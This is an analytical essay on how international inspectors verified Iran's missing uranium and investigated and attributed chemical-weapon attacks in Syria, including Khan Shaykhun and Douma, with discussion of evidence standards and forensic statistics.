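In March 2022 inspectors verified that Iran had dissolved the metal and waste at its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. Iran declared that the material contained 302.7 kilograms of uranium. The inspectors found less, and Iran confirmed the shortfall. It sent revised accounts in April 2023, but the IAEA rejected them because they did not resolve the discrepancy. Iran sent corrected accounts in February 2024. According to a footnote in the IAEA's report of that month, the corrected accounts put the uranium in the waste below the amount Iran declared in 2003 and 2004.

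This correction balanced the books at Isfahan but revealed a shortfall in Tehran. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 kilograms of uranium and records 40 as metal and 60 as waste, so that nothing appears to be missing. If another plant dissolves the waste and finds only 50 kilograms of uranium, it can correct its receipts and balance its own books, but the correction shows that the laboratory had been 10 kilograms short all along.

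On 22 May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that the laboratory's balance included uranium that measurement errors could not explain. According to its August 2024 report, the agency justified this to Iran in July by saying that the old balance had been "approximative", based on the best method available at the time, and that dissolving the waste had allowed inspectors to measure its uranium accurately for the first time.

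A better measurement of one quantity can change the result of the test. If the waste measurement has a standard deviation of 3.6 kilograms and the other three measurements have 1 kilogram each, the balance has a standard deviation of about 4 kilograms, and a gap of 5 kilograms is too small to raise an alarm. If inspectors then measure the waste almost perfectly, the standard deviation of the balance falls to about 1.7 kilograms and the threshold to 2.9, so the same gap is well above it. In the Iranian case, both the estimate of the gap and its uncertainty changed.

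On 13 August 2024 the agency gave Iran its final results on the isotopic composition of the uranium from the experiments (its mix of heavier and lighter atoms). The agency had concluded that more uranium was missing than it had first told Iran, but it did not explain in its report why the isotopes mattered. They may have shown that some of the dissolved uranium came from elsewhere, which would mean that less of the laboratory's own uranium was accounted for.

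The agency's conclusion therefore changed mainly because of new measurements. New intelligence affected the separate question of what had happened to the missing uranium. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency assessed in May 2025 that the uranium used for neutron initiators at Lavisan-Shian belonged to about 10 kilograms of undeclared metal from the laboratory's experiments. This contradicted the 2015 information that the programme had not used the metal. The agency had apparently also matched particles at the laboratory to particles at Turquzabad, since Iran called the comparison "unprecedented" in its reply.

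### Iran's denial

Iran first answered in July 2024 that the uranium metal had been under "continuous" IAEA seal and that nobody had altered it. In October it called the agency's results "not correct" and said the accounts for the conversion plant "must be revised", although Iran itself had corrected them in February. The agency refused, saying that the corrected accounts matched its measurements and that reopening them would not help resolve the gap at the laboratory. The IAEA's report of February 2025 recorded no further progress.

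In June 2025 Iran still maintained in its note to the IAEA that "there was no material imbalance" at the laboratory, again citing the seals. The seals would answer an accusation that someone had removed uranium after 2003, but the suspicion was that the uranium had already left when the agency applied them. If Iran overstated the contents of a drum in 2003, a seal would only have preserved what was actually inside. Butt's argument in 2014 has the same weakness. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Iran NPT Safeguards Report February 2024* (2024) goes too far in the other direction by calling the correction an admission that Iran "falsely declared" the contents. The figure was wrong, but an honest chemist could also have overestimated the uranium in a drum of waste.

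Iran also complained that the agency had never raised the uranium metal with it, but the two sides had been discussing the missing uranium for a year. Iran's objection that the Board had closed such issues in 2015 also fails here, because inspectors made the decisive measurement only in 2022.

Iran could have made a stronger argument by questioning the agency's figure for how much uranium went into the experiments. Dissolving the waste showed accurately how much came out, but Iran had said in 2012 that the records needed to establish the amount used no longer existed. If the figure for the uranium used was too high, some of the missing material never existed. The agency presumably allowed for this when it ruled out measurement error. But its reports of 2024 and February 2025 give neither the size of the gap nor its standard deviation, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Publishing both numbers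 would let other specialists check the conclusion without seeing secret intelligence.

### What the balance cannot show

The IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June 2025 mentions the laboratory only in its preamble. The Board noted there that some uranium was "still unaccounted for", and that the agency could not determine whether Iran had consumed it, mixed it with declared material or kept it outside safeguards. The Board did not treat the missing uranium as a separate breach.

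That was a sensible use of the evidence. A statistical test can show that a gap is too large for measurement error to be a likely explanation, but it cannot reveal anyone's intentions. Careless chemists who poured residue down a drain could leave the same gap as officials who took metal for a weapons programme. The claim that the metal went into neutron initiators is much less certain than the claim that uranium is missing, because it depends on the agency's other information about Lavisan-Shian, where the agency had no uranium particles to test.

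A material balance is also of little use for finding secret plants, because it starts from what a state has declared. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, observed that crises in Iraq, North Korea and Iran had drawn attention to the IAEA's difficulty in detecting such plants, but maintained that accountancy was still relevant. Accountancy can reveal a secret plant indirectly if the plant takes uranium from a declared one. If Iran supplied its pilot plant at Varamin entirely with undeclared ore, the accounts of its declared plants could have balanced while Varamin was running.

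## Whether chemical weapons were used in Syria

Investigators of an alleged chemical attack have to reconstruct an event that lasted minutes from soil and blood samples and witness accounts, sometimes without reaching the site. Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium they measure with the amount a state declared, but these investigators have no such record. From 2014, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigated whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons in Syria, but its mandate did not let it say who had used them. The mission showed beyond serious dispute that sarin, a nerve agent, had poisoned people at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Its finding of chlorine at Douma in 2018 rested on weaker evidence, and two OPCW inspectors contested it.

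### Why the mission could not name anyone

Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, created the mission in April 2014 as reports of chlorine attacks multiplied. He relied on his general authority to uphold the purpose of the Chemical Weapons Convention rather than the treaty's own procedure for investigating alleged use. The mission had no power to assign blame, which followed precedent. According to al-bab's *To Blame or Not to Blame?*, a chapter from a history of the Syrian controversy, UN investigators in the 1980s and the UN team that went to Syria in 2013 also lacked that power.

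The limit also suited the governments involved. The mission needed Syria's consent to work on its territory, and Syria agreed to the terms by letter in May 2014. A government that expected to be the main suspect had less reason to refuse a team that could not accuse it. Other governments did not want an official to make accusations on their behalf. When member states voted in June 2018 to let the organisation identify perpetrators, India objected that this gave the Director-General "unprecedented and unchecked powers" (Clingendael Spectator, *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons*, 2020).

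At first the limit did little harm, because from August 2015 a joint UN-OPCW body investigated who was responsible. Russia blocked its renewal in November 2017. When the reports from Douma came five months later, neither the OPCW nor the Security Council had a team with authority to name the attacker.

### Samples, witnesses and places out of reach

Investigators keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held a sample since its collection, because a laboratory result proves little if nobody knows where the sample came from. The OPCW's inspectors seal and photograph what they collect and take it to the organisation's own laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff usually split each sample and send the parts to two designated laboratories, which the OPCW has approved for such work and whose names it keeps secret. They can also add a control sample with known contents to check that the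 laboratories are working properly.

OPCW (2017), the mission's report on Khan Shaykhun, ranks evidence by how directly the team obtained it. Testimony given to the team in person and blood drawn in its presence count as primary evidence. Samples that witnesses bring count as secondary if photographs, documents and testimony support them. Unsupported samples, open-source material and information from governments rank last, which is sensible because such evidence can come from parties to the war.

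Inspectors often could not visit the site. In May 2014 attackers forced their convoy to turn back from the village of Kafr Zita. They also could not reach Ltamenah, the subject of a separate report (OPCW 2017). They again worked from a distance at Um Hosh, where mustard gas injured two women in September 2016. The women's blood showed exposure to the gas, and Russia handed over a mortar shell with traces of it, according to The New Arab's *UN*.

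Investigating from a distance works much better for some chemicals than others. Sarin leaves markers in blood for weeks, so a patient's blood is still good evidence after they have crossed a border. Chlorine breaks down quickly and leaves no marker as reliable, so evidence from the site matters more. In either case, inspectors depend on intermediaries to find witnesses. At Khan Shaykhun, these included the Syrian Civil Defence, or White Helmets, a rescue organisation that worked in rebel areas.

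### Khan Shaykhun, 2017

On the morning of 4 April 2017, people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria, began to collapse with convulsions and pinpoint pupils. The fact-finding mission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) estimated that about 100 people died and at least 200 others survived acute exposure. Its inspectors never visited the town because the OPCW Director-General decided that the danger outweighed any further corroboration they could have obtained there.

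Two inspectors left within about a day and attended the autopsies of three victims who had died in a neighbouring country. All three bodies contained sarin or a closely related chemical. On 8 April the team watched hospital staff take blood from ten survivors, seven of whom tested positive. One of the three who tested negative appeared to have ordinary blast or impact injuries, which suggests that the test did not come back positive regardless of exposure.

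Medical organisations in rebel territory had also supplied blood samples, but the inspectors could not verify their chain of custody. Two of the donors' names matched those of people from whom the team took blood itself. DNA analysis showed that the samples came from the same two people. The probability of a chance match between strangers was less than one in a billion. One of the two gave the team blood on 1 May, almost four weeks after the attack, and it still tested positive.

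The team confirmed exposure in 20 people. It had witnessed the sampling of 11 of them and accepted the other nine partly because of the DNA matches. Two genuine samples make wholesale fabrication very unlikely, though they do not prove that every other sample from the same suppliers is genuine.

The White Helmets and the Syrian government each supplied soil samples from the same crater in the road. Laboratories, including the government's own, found sarin in both sets. The Century Foundation's *No Justice for Khan Sheikhoun* notes that this agreement between enemies helped to dispel doubts about the chain of custody. Neither side had a reason to invent evidence that would support the other.

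The evidence for use was weaker than the evidence for exposure. Two witnesses presented by the government described rebels storing munitions in a house, and a cloud over a "chemical warehouse". If a conventional bomb had struck a hidden stock of sarin, the victims' blood tests would have shown the same results. But the team also had the contaminated crater, and most of the casualties were downhill from it, as expected for a vapour heavier than air. It called the exposure "incontrovertible" and the crater the likely source, then concluded that such a release "can only be determined as" the use of a chemical weapon. It admitted that it could not establish the means of delivery with much confidence. The evidence strongly supports deliberate use, but "can only" is too strong given the team's uncertainty about how the sarin got there.

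### Douma, 2018

Douma, a suburb of Damascus, was the last rebel-held part of its district. On 7 April 2018, during a government bombardment, reports and videos appeared of dozens of people dead in an apartment building. The rebels surrendered the next day, so inspectors could visit, but only under the guard of Russian military police and in territory just captured by the Syrian government, their main suspect.

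A UN security team that went ahead on 18 April encountered a crowd and gunfire, and the inspectors first entered Douma on 21 April, two weeks after the incident. By then the dead had been buried. The OPCW considered exhuming them but dropped the idea after Syria set conditions. Syrian officials also did not open several locked apartments in the building. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* notes that the inspectors recorded signs of tampering.

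They found two yellow gas cylinders about 1.4 metres long. One lay on the roof terrace of the building where the videos showed the dead, with its nozzle over a hole in the concrete. The other lay on a bed in a top-floor apartment elsewhere, below a hole in the roof. The team collected or received 129 samples and had 44 analysed. OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019) excludes nerve agents as far as the tests could show, and makes the case for chlorine by elimination:

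- Two wood samples contained bornyl chloride, which forms when hydrogen chloride meets a natural compound in conifer wood. Chlorine gas produces hydrogen chloride as it breaks down, but so do phosgene and cyanogen chloride, and hydrochloric acid could have the same effect.
- All the wood samples contained trichlorophenol. Hydrogen chloride does not produce it, so phosgene or cyanogen chloride alone cannot explain it. Chlorine can, but so can household bleach.
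- The inspectors saw no bleaching or discoloration at either place. In the bedroom, the lamps, pipes and drawer handles had corroded.

Chlorine gas is the simplest explanation for all of this. The bornyl chloride is the weakest part of the evidence. Russia pointed out, in questions reproduced in OPCW (2019), that the two laboratories had agreed on a chlorinated product in only one of 33 environmental samples. The secretariat replied only that it considered each laboratory's findings "factual", which does not explain the difference.

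The 39 witnesses disagreed. Some hospital staff said that smoke and dust from the shelling had caused the breathing problems, and that panic began when a stranger ran in shouting "Chemical!" Others described a smell like strong cleaning products, a yellow-green cloud and people dying on the stairs. The team interviewed 13 of them in Damascus, under a government that denied the attack, and 26 elsewhere. In January 2025, after the government had fallen, two doctors and a paramedic from Douma told the news agency AFP that Syrian security officials had pressured them into denying the attack. Their statements weaken the smoke-and-dust account considerably, though the new rulers may have influenced them too.

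The team expressed different levels of confidence in its conclusions. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was "likely" chlorine gas. It considered the cylinders only a "possible" source, and it could not link the victims' symptoms to any specific chemical. The team therefore did not conclude that chlorine from these cylinders killed 43 people.

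| Incident | Did inspectors reach the site? | Main evidence | Wording on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three villages, 2014 | Turned back from one under attack | Various sources | Chlorine, "with a high degree of confidence" |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | No | Blood, autopsies, soil from both sides | "Can only be determined as" use of sarin |
| Douma, 2018 | After two weeks | Wood and other samples, cylinders, divided witnesses | "Reasonable grounds"; "likely" chlorine gas |

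"A high degree of confidence" and "reasonable grounds" do not belong to one scale. The first sounds stronger, but the wording does not show whether the 2014 evidence was better. The Douma team did state in a footnote that it was applying the reasonable-grounds standard. The findings would have been easier to compare if every team had applied a fixed standard and given a separate level of confidence for each part of its conclusion.

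### The inspectors who disagreed

In May 2019 a group of British academics published an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer and inspector who had worked on the case in Syria. He thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. He thought a shell was the more likely cause of the hole in the roof terrace, and he could not explain how the other cylinder had passed through the roof with its valve intact.

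The final report did not mention his view. Fernando Arias, who had succeeded Üzümcü, said the assessment pointed towards attribution, which was outside the mission's mandate, and should go to the new team set up to identify perpetrators. That answer was weak because the mission had itself reported that the damage to the roofs and cylinders was consistent with an impact. A contrary opinion about the same damage belonged in the same report.

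The mission had grounds for preferring its own conclusion, because it had consulted experts from three countries, who worked separately and used different methods, and their models reproduced the damage. Russia's objections, which overlapped with Henderson's, varied in strength. Its experts took traces of the explosive TNT as evidence of a shell, but the laboratories had found TNT in 20 samples from a town that had just been bombarded for weeks, and such widespread traces could not show what had made one hole.

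Russia also argued that the impact speeds the experts had modelled, 30 to 60 metres per second, were too low for a cylinder dropped from a helicopter. It equated those speeds with a drop from 45 to 180 metres, but said helicopters flew at 2,000 metres or more over towns. A cylinder dropped from there, it said, would land at about 200 metres per second and do far more damage. That figure ignores air resistance. A cylinder weighing perhaps 130 kilograms and falling on its side would reach only about 70 metres per second from any height, not far above the range in the models. The secretariat did not make this argument, and replied instead that the mission had assumed nothing about aircraft or altitude because its mandate did not cover them.

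A second inspector, the chemist Brendan Whelan, had complained in a June 2018 email about a shortened draft, OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018). WikiLeaks published the email in November 2019. He objected that the draft called the levels of chlorinated compounds high when most were traces, and that it described the cylinders as the likely source of the chemical when the evidence showed only that they might have been. The interim report that the OPCW published in July 2018 left both claims out. The final report referred only to "levels" and called the cylinders a possible source, so the published reports largely met his objections on these points.

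His concern about the victims was harder to answer. According to leaked notes, toxicologists whom the team consulted in June 2018 said the symptoms did not match chlorine exposure. The victims had foamed heavily at the mouth and apparently collapsed without trying to escape, whereas chlorine usually irritates people enough to make them flee. But very high concentrations in a closed space can kill within minutes, and because the gas is heavier than air, it could have sunk from the roof into the floors below. Chlorine could therefore have caused the deaths, but this does not establish that it did. The final report said that a wide range of chemicals could explain the signs, but it should also have told readers that some experts had doubted chlorine.

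Syria and Russia took up the inspectors' case. Russia had Henderson speak by video at an informal meeting of Security Council members in January 2020. In October it proposed that José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, address the Council on Douma, but the proposal did not get enough votes.

In February 2020, Arias published the results of an inquiry by outside investigators, who found that both men had breached confidentiality. They also found that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and was not a member of the mission, which he disputed. Whelan had left the organisation in 2018, before most of the analysis, and the last laboratory results arrived in February 2019. Arias stood by the mission's conclusions. The inquiry gave reasons to trust the two men's knowledge of the case less, but it investigated a leak and could not settle how the cylinders had reached the buildings.

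Critics have also argued that the investigation did not follow proper procedure. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW fact-finding mission* contends that the convention required a final report within 30 days of the team's return and forbade the Director-General to interfere. But the mission worked under his general authority and on terms agreed with Syria, so these rules probably did not bind it. The note's criticism about openness is stronger. In March 2019 the OPCW's Executive Council voted down a proposal for the whole team to brief member states, which would have let governments hear the disagreement directly.

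Henderson's evidence, even if he was right, would bear mostly on who released the gas, because a release by rebels would also count as use. To defeat the finding of use, the critics must also explain the chlorinated compounds, the corrosion and the witnesses who smelled chlorine that night. Rebels could have spilled bleach and acid to imitate the traces, but mixing the two produces chlorine gas. The finding of a chlorine release therefore still meets the mission's own standard of reasonable grounds, despite the dissent. The dissenters had a much stronger case that the first draft overstated the evidence and that the mission had not shown what killed the people in the videos.

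OPCW investigators who reopened the case between January 2021 and December 2022 supported the mission's finding. Arias said they had also "refuted all other alleged scenarios", according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. Their work strengthens the finding, but they belonged to the same organisation as the mission.

### Salisbury, 2018

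In March 2018, a month before Douma, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, his daughter and a police officer in the English city of Salisbury. Britain asked the OPCW to check its findings. The organisation confirmed that the substance was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union, but did not say who was responsible.

The OPCW's work on the Salisbury poisoning was much easier than anything the mission did in Syria. Britain invited the inspectors, controlled the scene and wanted an answer, and the victims were in hospital. The OPCW also only had to identify the chemical. British police then gathered other kinds of evidence, and in September 2018 prosecutors announced that there was enough to charge two Russians. The British government held the Russian state responsible because of the type of chemical, the suspects'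 experience and the motive.

Russia still disputed the findings. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had detected BZ, an incapacitating drug that Western armies had once held. The OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample, a routine safeguard. Outsiders had learned part of a confidential result without knowing what it meant, which led to a rival account.

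### What chemistry can say about origin

Salisbury shows that identifying a substance and tracing its maker are separate tasks. The second is the work of chemical forensics, which OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), written by a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers after two years of study, covers in detail. Chemists can use a sample's impurities, isotopes and trace elements to infer how it was made, from which ingredients, and whether it came from the same batch as another sample. The group describes this as one element in a wider investigation. It can link a sample to a production method or a stock, but it cannot show who took the chemical from that stock or ordered its use.

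The method also depends on the chemical. Sarin contains many by-products of its manufacture that laboratories can compare. The Novichok used in Salisbury was so pure that it contained few. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial product, and at Douma the laboratories studied its effects on wood and dust, which give very little indication of where the chlorine was made.

Forensic scientists often express the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio:

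likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the sample came from the suspected source ÷ probability of the evidence if it came from elsewhere

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that some sarin came from a particular stockpile, and then find an unusual impurity in the sarin. If sarin from that stockpile would show the impurity 90% of the time and other sarin only 1% of the time, the ratio is 90. The odds rise from 1:9 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. People often mistake such ratios for the probability that the stockpile was the source.

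The 1% figure is hard to establish because chemical attacks are rare, reference collections are small, and governments are reluctant to share data about nerve agents. If chemists had tested 20 samples from other sources and found the impurity in none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The ratio would then be only about 6, and the chance that the sarin came from the stockpile about 42%. The shortage of reference data is the main difference from the DNA matches at Khan Shaykhun, where scientists could calculate a tiny probability because they know how common each genetic marker is in large populations.

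The working group made 19 recommendations, including joint exercises for the designated laboratories and closer work with forensic specialists outside the chemical weapons field. It also examined a shared forensic database and machine learning on small datasets. A database would help most, because even better algorithms cannot determine how rare an impurity is without measurements from enough samples.

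## Who used chemical weapons in Syria

Unlike the Fact-Finding Mission, two bodies have had the authority to say who used chemical weapons in Syria. The UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two before Russian vetoes ended its mandate in November 2017. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) began work in 2019 and has since blamed Syrian forces for six more attacks and Islamic State for one. It published each finding at least three years after the attack and used a standard of proof close to the one required for an arrest.

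### The Joint Investigative Mechanism and its scale

The Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism in August 2015, by a unanimous vote that included Russia. Its task was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the people, groups or governments behind attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had already found to have happened or likely happened. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes this mandate as unique in the history of UN and OPCW investigations. The Mechanism's three-member panel therefore wrote its own scale of evidence, which appears in the Mechanism's *Third report* (2016).

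| Grade | The panel's definition |
|---|---|
| Overwhelming | "Highly convincing evidence to support a finding" |
| Substantial | "Very solid evidence to support a finding" |
| Sufficient | Credible and reliable evidence that lets the panel find that a party was involved |
| Insufficient | No finding |

The panel accuses a party only if the evidence is at least "sufficient", its second-lowest grade. The definition of that grade is nearly circular, since evidence is sufficient if it is good enough for a finding. "Sufficient" is probably close to "reasonable grounds to believe", though the panel did not relate its grades to any legal standard. All its conclusions in 2016 rested on "sufficient" information, so readers could not tell whether it was surer of some than of others.

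The panel examined nine attacks. In August 2016 it concluded that government helicopters had released toxic chemicals at Talmenes and Sarmin, and that Islamic State had fired shells of sulphur mustard at Marea. It came close to a conclusion on three more attacks and found too little evidence on the other three. That October, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Fourth report* (2016) also attributed the attack at Qmenas to the government. Two new witnesses had noticed a strong smell immediately after a device fell from a helicopter, and photographs and satellite images showed damaged vegetation at the spot.

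At Sarmin, a device fell through the ventilation shaft of a house and killed the family of six inside. The damage was consistent with a heavy object dropped from a great height without a large explosion. The government said it had flown no aircraft that day but supplied no records. Witnesses and other sources reported a Syrian helicopter overhead. The panel considered whether rebels could have flown the helicopter, since the government had left 15 helicopters, nine of them thought to be working, at a base it lost. It found no evidence that rebels were flying any, and thought it very unlikely that one could have escaped the government's air defences.

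The unresolved cases are good evidence that the panel did not simply accept the opposition's account. It found that some impact sites had been altered, and that remnants from elsewhere had apparently been planted at a few. At Kafr Zita on 18 April 2014, neither side denied that chlorine had been used, and the government confirmed an air strike. But the panel could not tell whether the bomb had contained chlorine or had hit a store of it on the ground. Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told TASS in September 2016 that the findings against the government rested entirely on witnesses from the opposition and its sympathisers. He was wrong about Sarmin, where forensic experts had analysed the damage.

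The government also withheld records that could have cleared it. It told the Mechanism that it had no flight plans for the relevant operations, but in October 2016 it cited a Syrian committee that had reviewed flight plans at two of the bases. The Mechanism asked for details and had received no reply when it reported later that month. The Mechanism traced the helicopters to the two bases but could not confirm who had commanded the squadrons.

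### Khan Shaykhun and the Russian vetoes

On 26 October 2017 the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) blamed Islamic State for the mustard gas at Um Hosh and the Syrian government for the sarin at Khan Shaykhun. The panel now said it was "confident", a word that is not on its scale.

The panel's investigators had visited Shayrat, the Syrian airbase from which the aircraft was suspected to have come, but not Khan Shaykhun. Armed conflict continued there, a terrorist group held the town, and someone had filled the crater with concrete. A chemist writing in the Russian International Affairs Council's *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism* objects that the panel left out contradictory interviews and relied on inconclusive satellite images. The panel also could not explain why some hospital records put admissions before the time of the attack. These problems weaken the reconstruction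 of that morning, but they do not explain why the sarin contained a chemical component that, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*, linked it to the sarin Syria had produced.

The same chemist says that concern about the quality of the investigation led Russia to cast three vetoes within a month. But Russia cast the first on 24 October, two days before the findings came out, saying it wanted to read them before extending the mandate. On 16 and 17 November it vetoed a renewal and then a 30-day extension, and the Mechanism closed.

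### The June 2018 decision and the new standard

Russia has no veto in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where every member has one vote. On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 that the secretariat "shall put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The mandate covered attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had found to have occurred, or likely occurred, but on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not reported. The secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work a year after the vote.

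In April 2020 the OPCW published the IIT's first report, which applied the reasonable-grounds standard. The team cited the practice of earlier inquiries and argued that accusations this serious call for further investigation by courts, which can apply a stricter standard. It also noted that the convention already requires the secretariat to inform the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, of mere "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties" about a member's compliance.

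Syria refused to deal with the IIT. The IAEA Board may count a state's refusal against it, but the IIT drew no inference from Syria's. This was the better course for an accusation about one particular air raid, because a government that rejected the IIT's authority would have refused whether or not its air force had dropped the bomb.

### From bomb fragments to an air brigade

The attack of 30 March 2017 on Ltamenah, a rebel-held town north of Hama, shows how the IIT worked. At about six in the morning, a munition fell south of the town and detonated unusually quietly. At least 60 people fell ill, with symptoms including shaking, pinpoint pupils and loss of consciousness. Nobody is known to have died.

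The investigators began with the metal fragments. Munitions specialists recognised a tail fin, two filling plugs and a mixing arm, and thought it "more than likely" that they came from an M4000, a 350-kilogram chemical bomb that Syria had designed and built. The M4000 holds the ingredients of sarin in two compartments, and the crew mixes them with the arm before loading the bomb onto an aircraft. A conventional bomb would have left a larger crater and smaller, sharper fragments.

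Chemical analysis then linked the bomb to Syria's sarin programme. The two filling plugs were intact and difficult for specialists to open. Laboratories found chemicals inside that were consistent with sarin made by the Syrian method. The team also had a laboratory make sarin from a precursor sampled from Syria's stockpile, and the by-products strongly resembled those found at Ltamenah.

The remaining evidence concerned the aircraft. Spotters who warned rebel areas of air raids reported that a Su-22 bomber had left Shayrat airbase and struck Ltamenah at around 6:00. Other sources reported that a Su-22 left the base at 5:36 and returned at 6:03. Ltamenah is about 95 kilometres from the base, a flight of a little over six minutes at 900 kilometres an hour, so the pilot could have dropped the bomb at any time between about 5:42 and 5:57. That fits the witnesses' "approximately 6:00" only if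 the bomb fell slightly before the hour.

Only the Syrian air force flew the Su-22 in that part of the war. The rebels had no aircraft there, Russia had retired its version of the plane by 1998, and flight data showed no American-led coalition aircraft in the area. Two Su-22 squadrons operated from Shayrat. Both belonged to the 50th Brigade of the 22nd Air Division, and the IIT named that brigade.

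The team did not attribute the Ltamenah attacks to anyone further up the chain of command. It thought that such attacks required orders from the highest level, and had some information that only the commander-in-chief could approve them. But it could not establish who gave the order to the required degree of certainty. The standard is low, but the team did not have enough evidence to meet it, even for an accusation that many people would have found easy to believe.

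### Whether rebels could have staged the attack

Syria maintained that armed groups staged chemical attacks to turn the world against it. The IIT considered this claim and accepted that a well-prepared explosion on the ground could have produced the crater. But the fuze showed signs of working normally on impact, and anyone faking the attack would have had to put the right chemicals inside sealed metal parts.

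The team also asked whether rebels could have captured Syrian sarin or bombs. Syria had ruled this out by insisting that its stockpile had always been under its full control and that it had destroyed or used every M4000 by November 2013. Another possibility was that rebels had collected contaminated fragments from an old Syrian testing range. Fighters close to Islamic State had come near one, but the team could not confirm that they ever held it. The team also had information that Syria had tested the M4000 there with mustard gas, not sarin.

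The IIT added that people who had gone to such trouble to stage an attack would have publicised it and secured the evidence for outsiders. This argument is weaker, because conspirators can be careless. The sealed parts and the fuze are much stronger evidence against staging. Outsiders still have to take some of the case on trust, because only member states can read the classified annex containing the detailed chemical analysis.

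The IIT called its conclusions about all three attacks the only ones it could reasonably reach, a far stronger claim than having reasonable grounds for them. The evidence supports that claim better for the sarin attacks of 24 and 30 March than for the chlorine attack on Ltamenah's hospital on 25 March. In the hospital case, the IIT never obtained the cylinder, chemical analysis could not show where the chlorine came from, and a medical expert could not say with high confidence that chlorine had caused the symptoms. The finding therefore depended much more on witnesses and reports of a helicopter.

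### Later findings and their delays

| Attack | Chemical | Party blamed | Months from attack to finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint Investigative Mechanism** | | | |
| Talmenes, April 2014 | Probably chlorine | Government | 28 |
| Sarmin, March 2015 | Probably chlorine | Government | 17 |
| Qmenas, March 2015 | Probably chlorine | Government | 19 |
| Marea, 21 August 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | 12 |
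| Um Hosh, September 2016 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | 13 |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | Government | 6 |
| **IIT** | | | |
| Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | Sarin and chlorine | Government | 36 |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Government | 38 |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Government | 57 |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | 101 |
| Kafr Zita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Government | 111 |

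The attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Ltamenah came within days of each other, probably as parts of one campaign to defend Hama. The Mechanism attributed the first after six months, but the IIT attributed the second only after three years. The IIT's investigation took about nine months, and most of the delay came from the vetoes, the negotiation of a new mandate and the recruitment of a new team.

At Saraqib, the team found that a Syrian helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town* reports that a dozen people needed treatment. Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021) reports that the team found no sign that a rogue unit was responsible, and noted that Syria's refusal to supply information breached the convention. Syria called the report "fabricated",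 according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

The Douma report of January 2023 covered what had happened as well as who was responsible, because the earlier Fact-Finding Mission had established neither the source of the gas nor the cause of the deaths. It concluded that a helicopter of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit, had dropped two cylinders of chlorine, killing 43 named people (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* quotes the summary).

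### What investigators could check after Assad

Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's Director-General took a member of the IIT to Damascus, the first time anyone from the team had been in Syria, according to OPCW (2026). The new government gave the investigators full access and provided documents on an attack at Kafr Zita on 1 October 2016.

In its fifth report, OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a hospital in Syria, injuring 35 named people. The investigators looked for concrete evidence to support the old government's denials and found none. The lack of such evidence counts somewhat against Assad's forces, but the officials who could have defended them had gone, and the new rulers came from the side that the old government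 had bombed.

The cylinder was better evidence because the OPCW had kept it in storage since April 2017. To test whether someone could have staged the scene, laboratories studied the corrosion inside the cylinder, chemical changes in its paint and the loss of zinc from its brass valve. The IIT still reported its conclusion on "reasonable grounds", so readers cannot tell how much the cylinder, the documents and full access increased its certainty.

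In May 2026 the OPCW reported that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites in Syria, according to Associated Press (2026). SNHR, a Syrian human rights group that has given the IIT information, argues that recovered material ties the state programme to the attacks on Ltamenah and Ghouta, a Damascus suburb where sarin killed hundreds of people in 2013. This is the group's own inference, and laboratories would have to compare the material with samples from the attacks to confirm it.

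The finds also weaken one step in the IIT's 2020 reasoning. The IIT had cited Syria's claim of full control over its stockpile as a reason to doubt that rebels had captured any of it. But since the government lied about the weapons it still had, it could also have lied about losing some. The Ltamenah finding still holds, because the evidence from the aircraft, the fuze and the sealed plugs does not rely on Syria's claims, and the hidden bombs make the government a more likely culprit overall.

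### The suspension of Syria's rights

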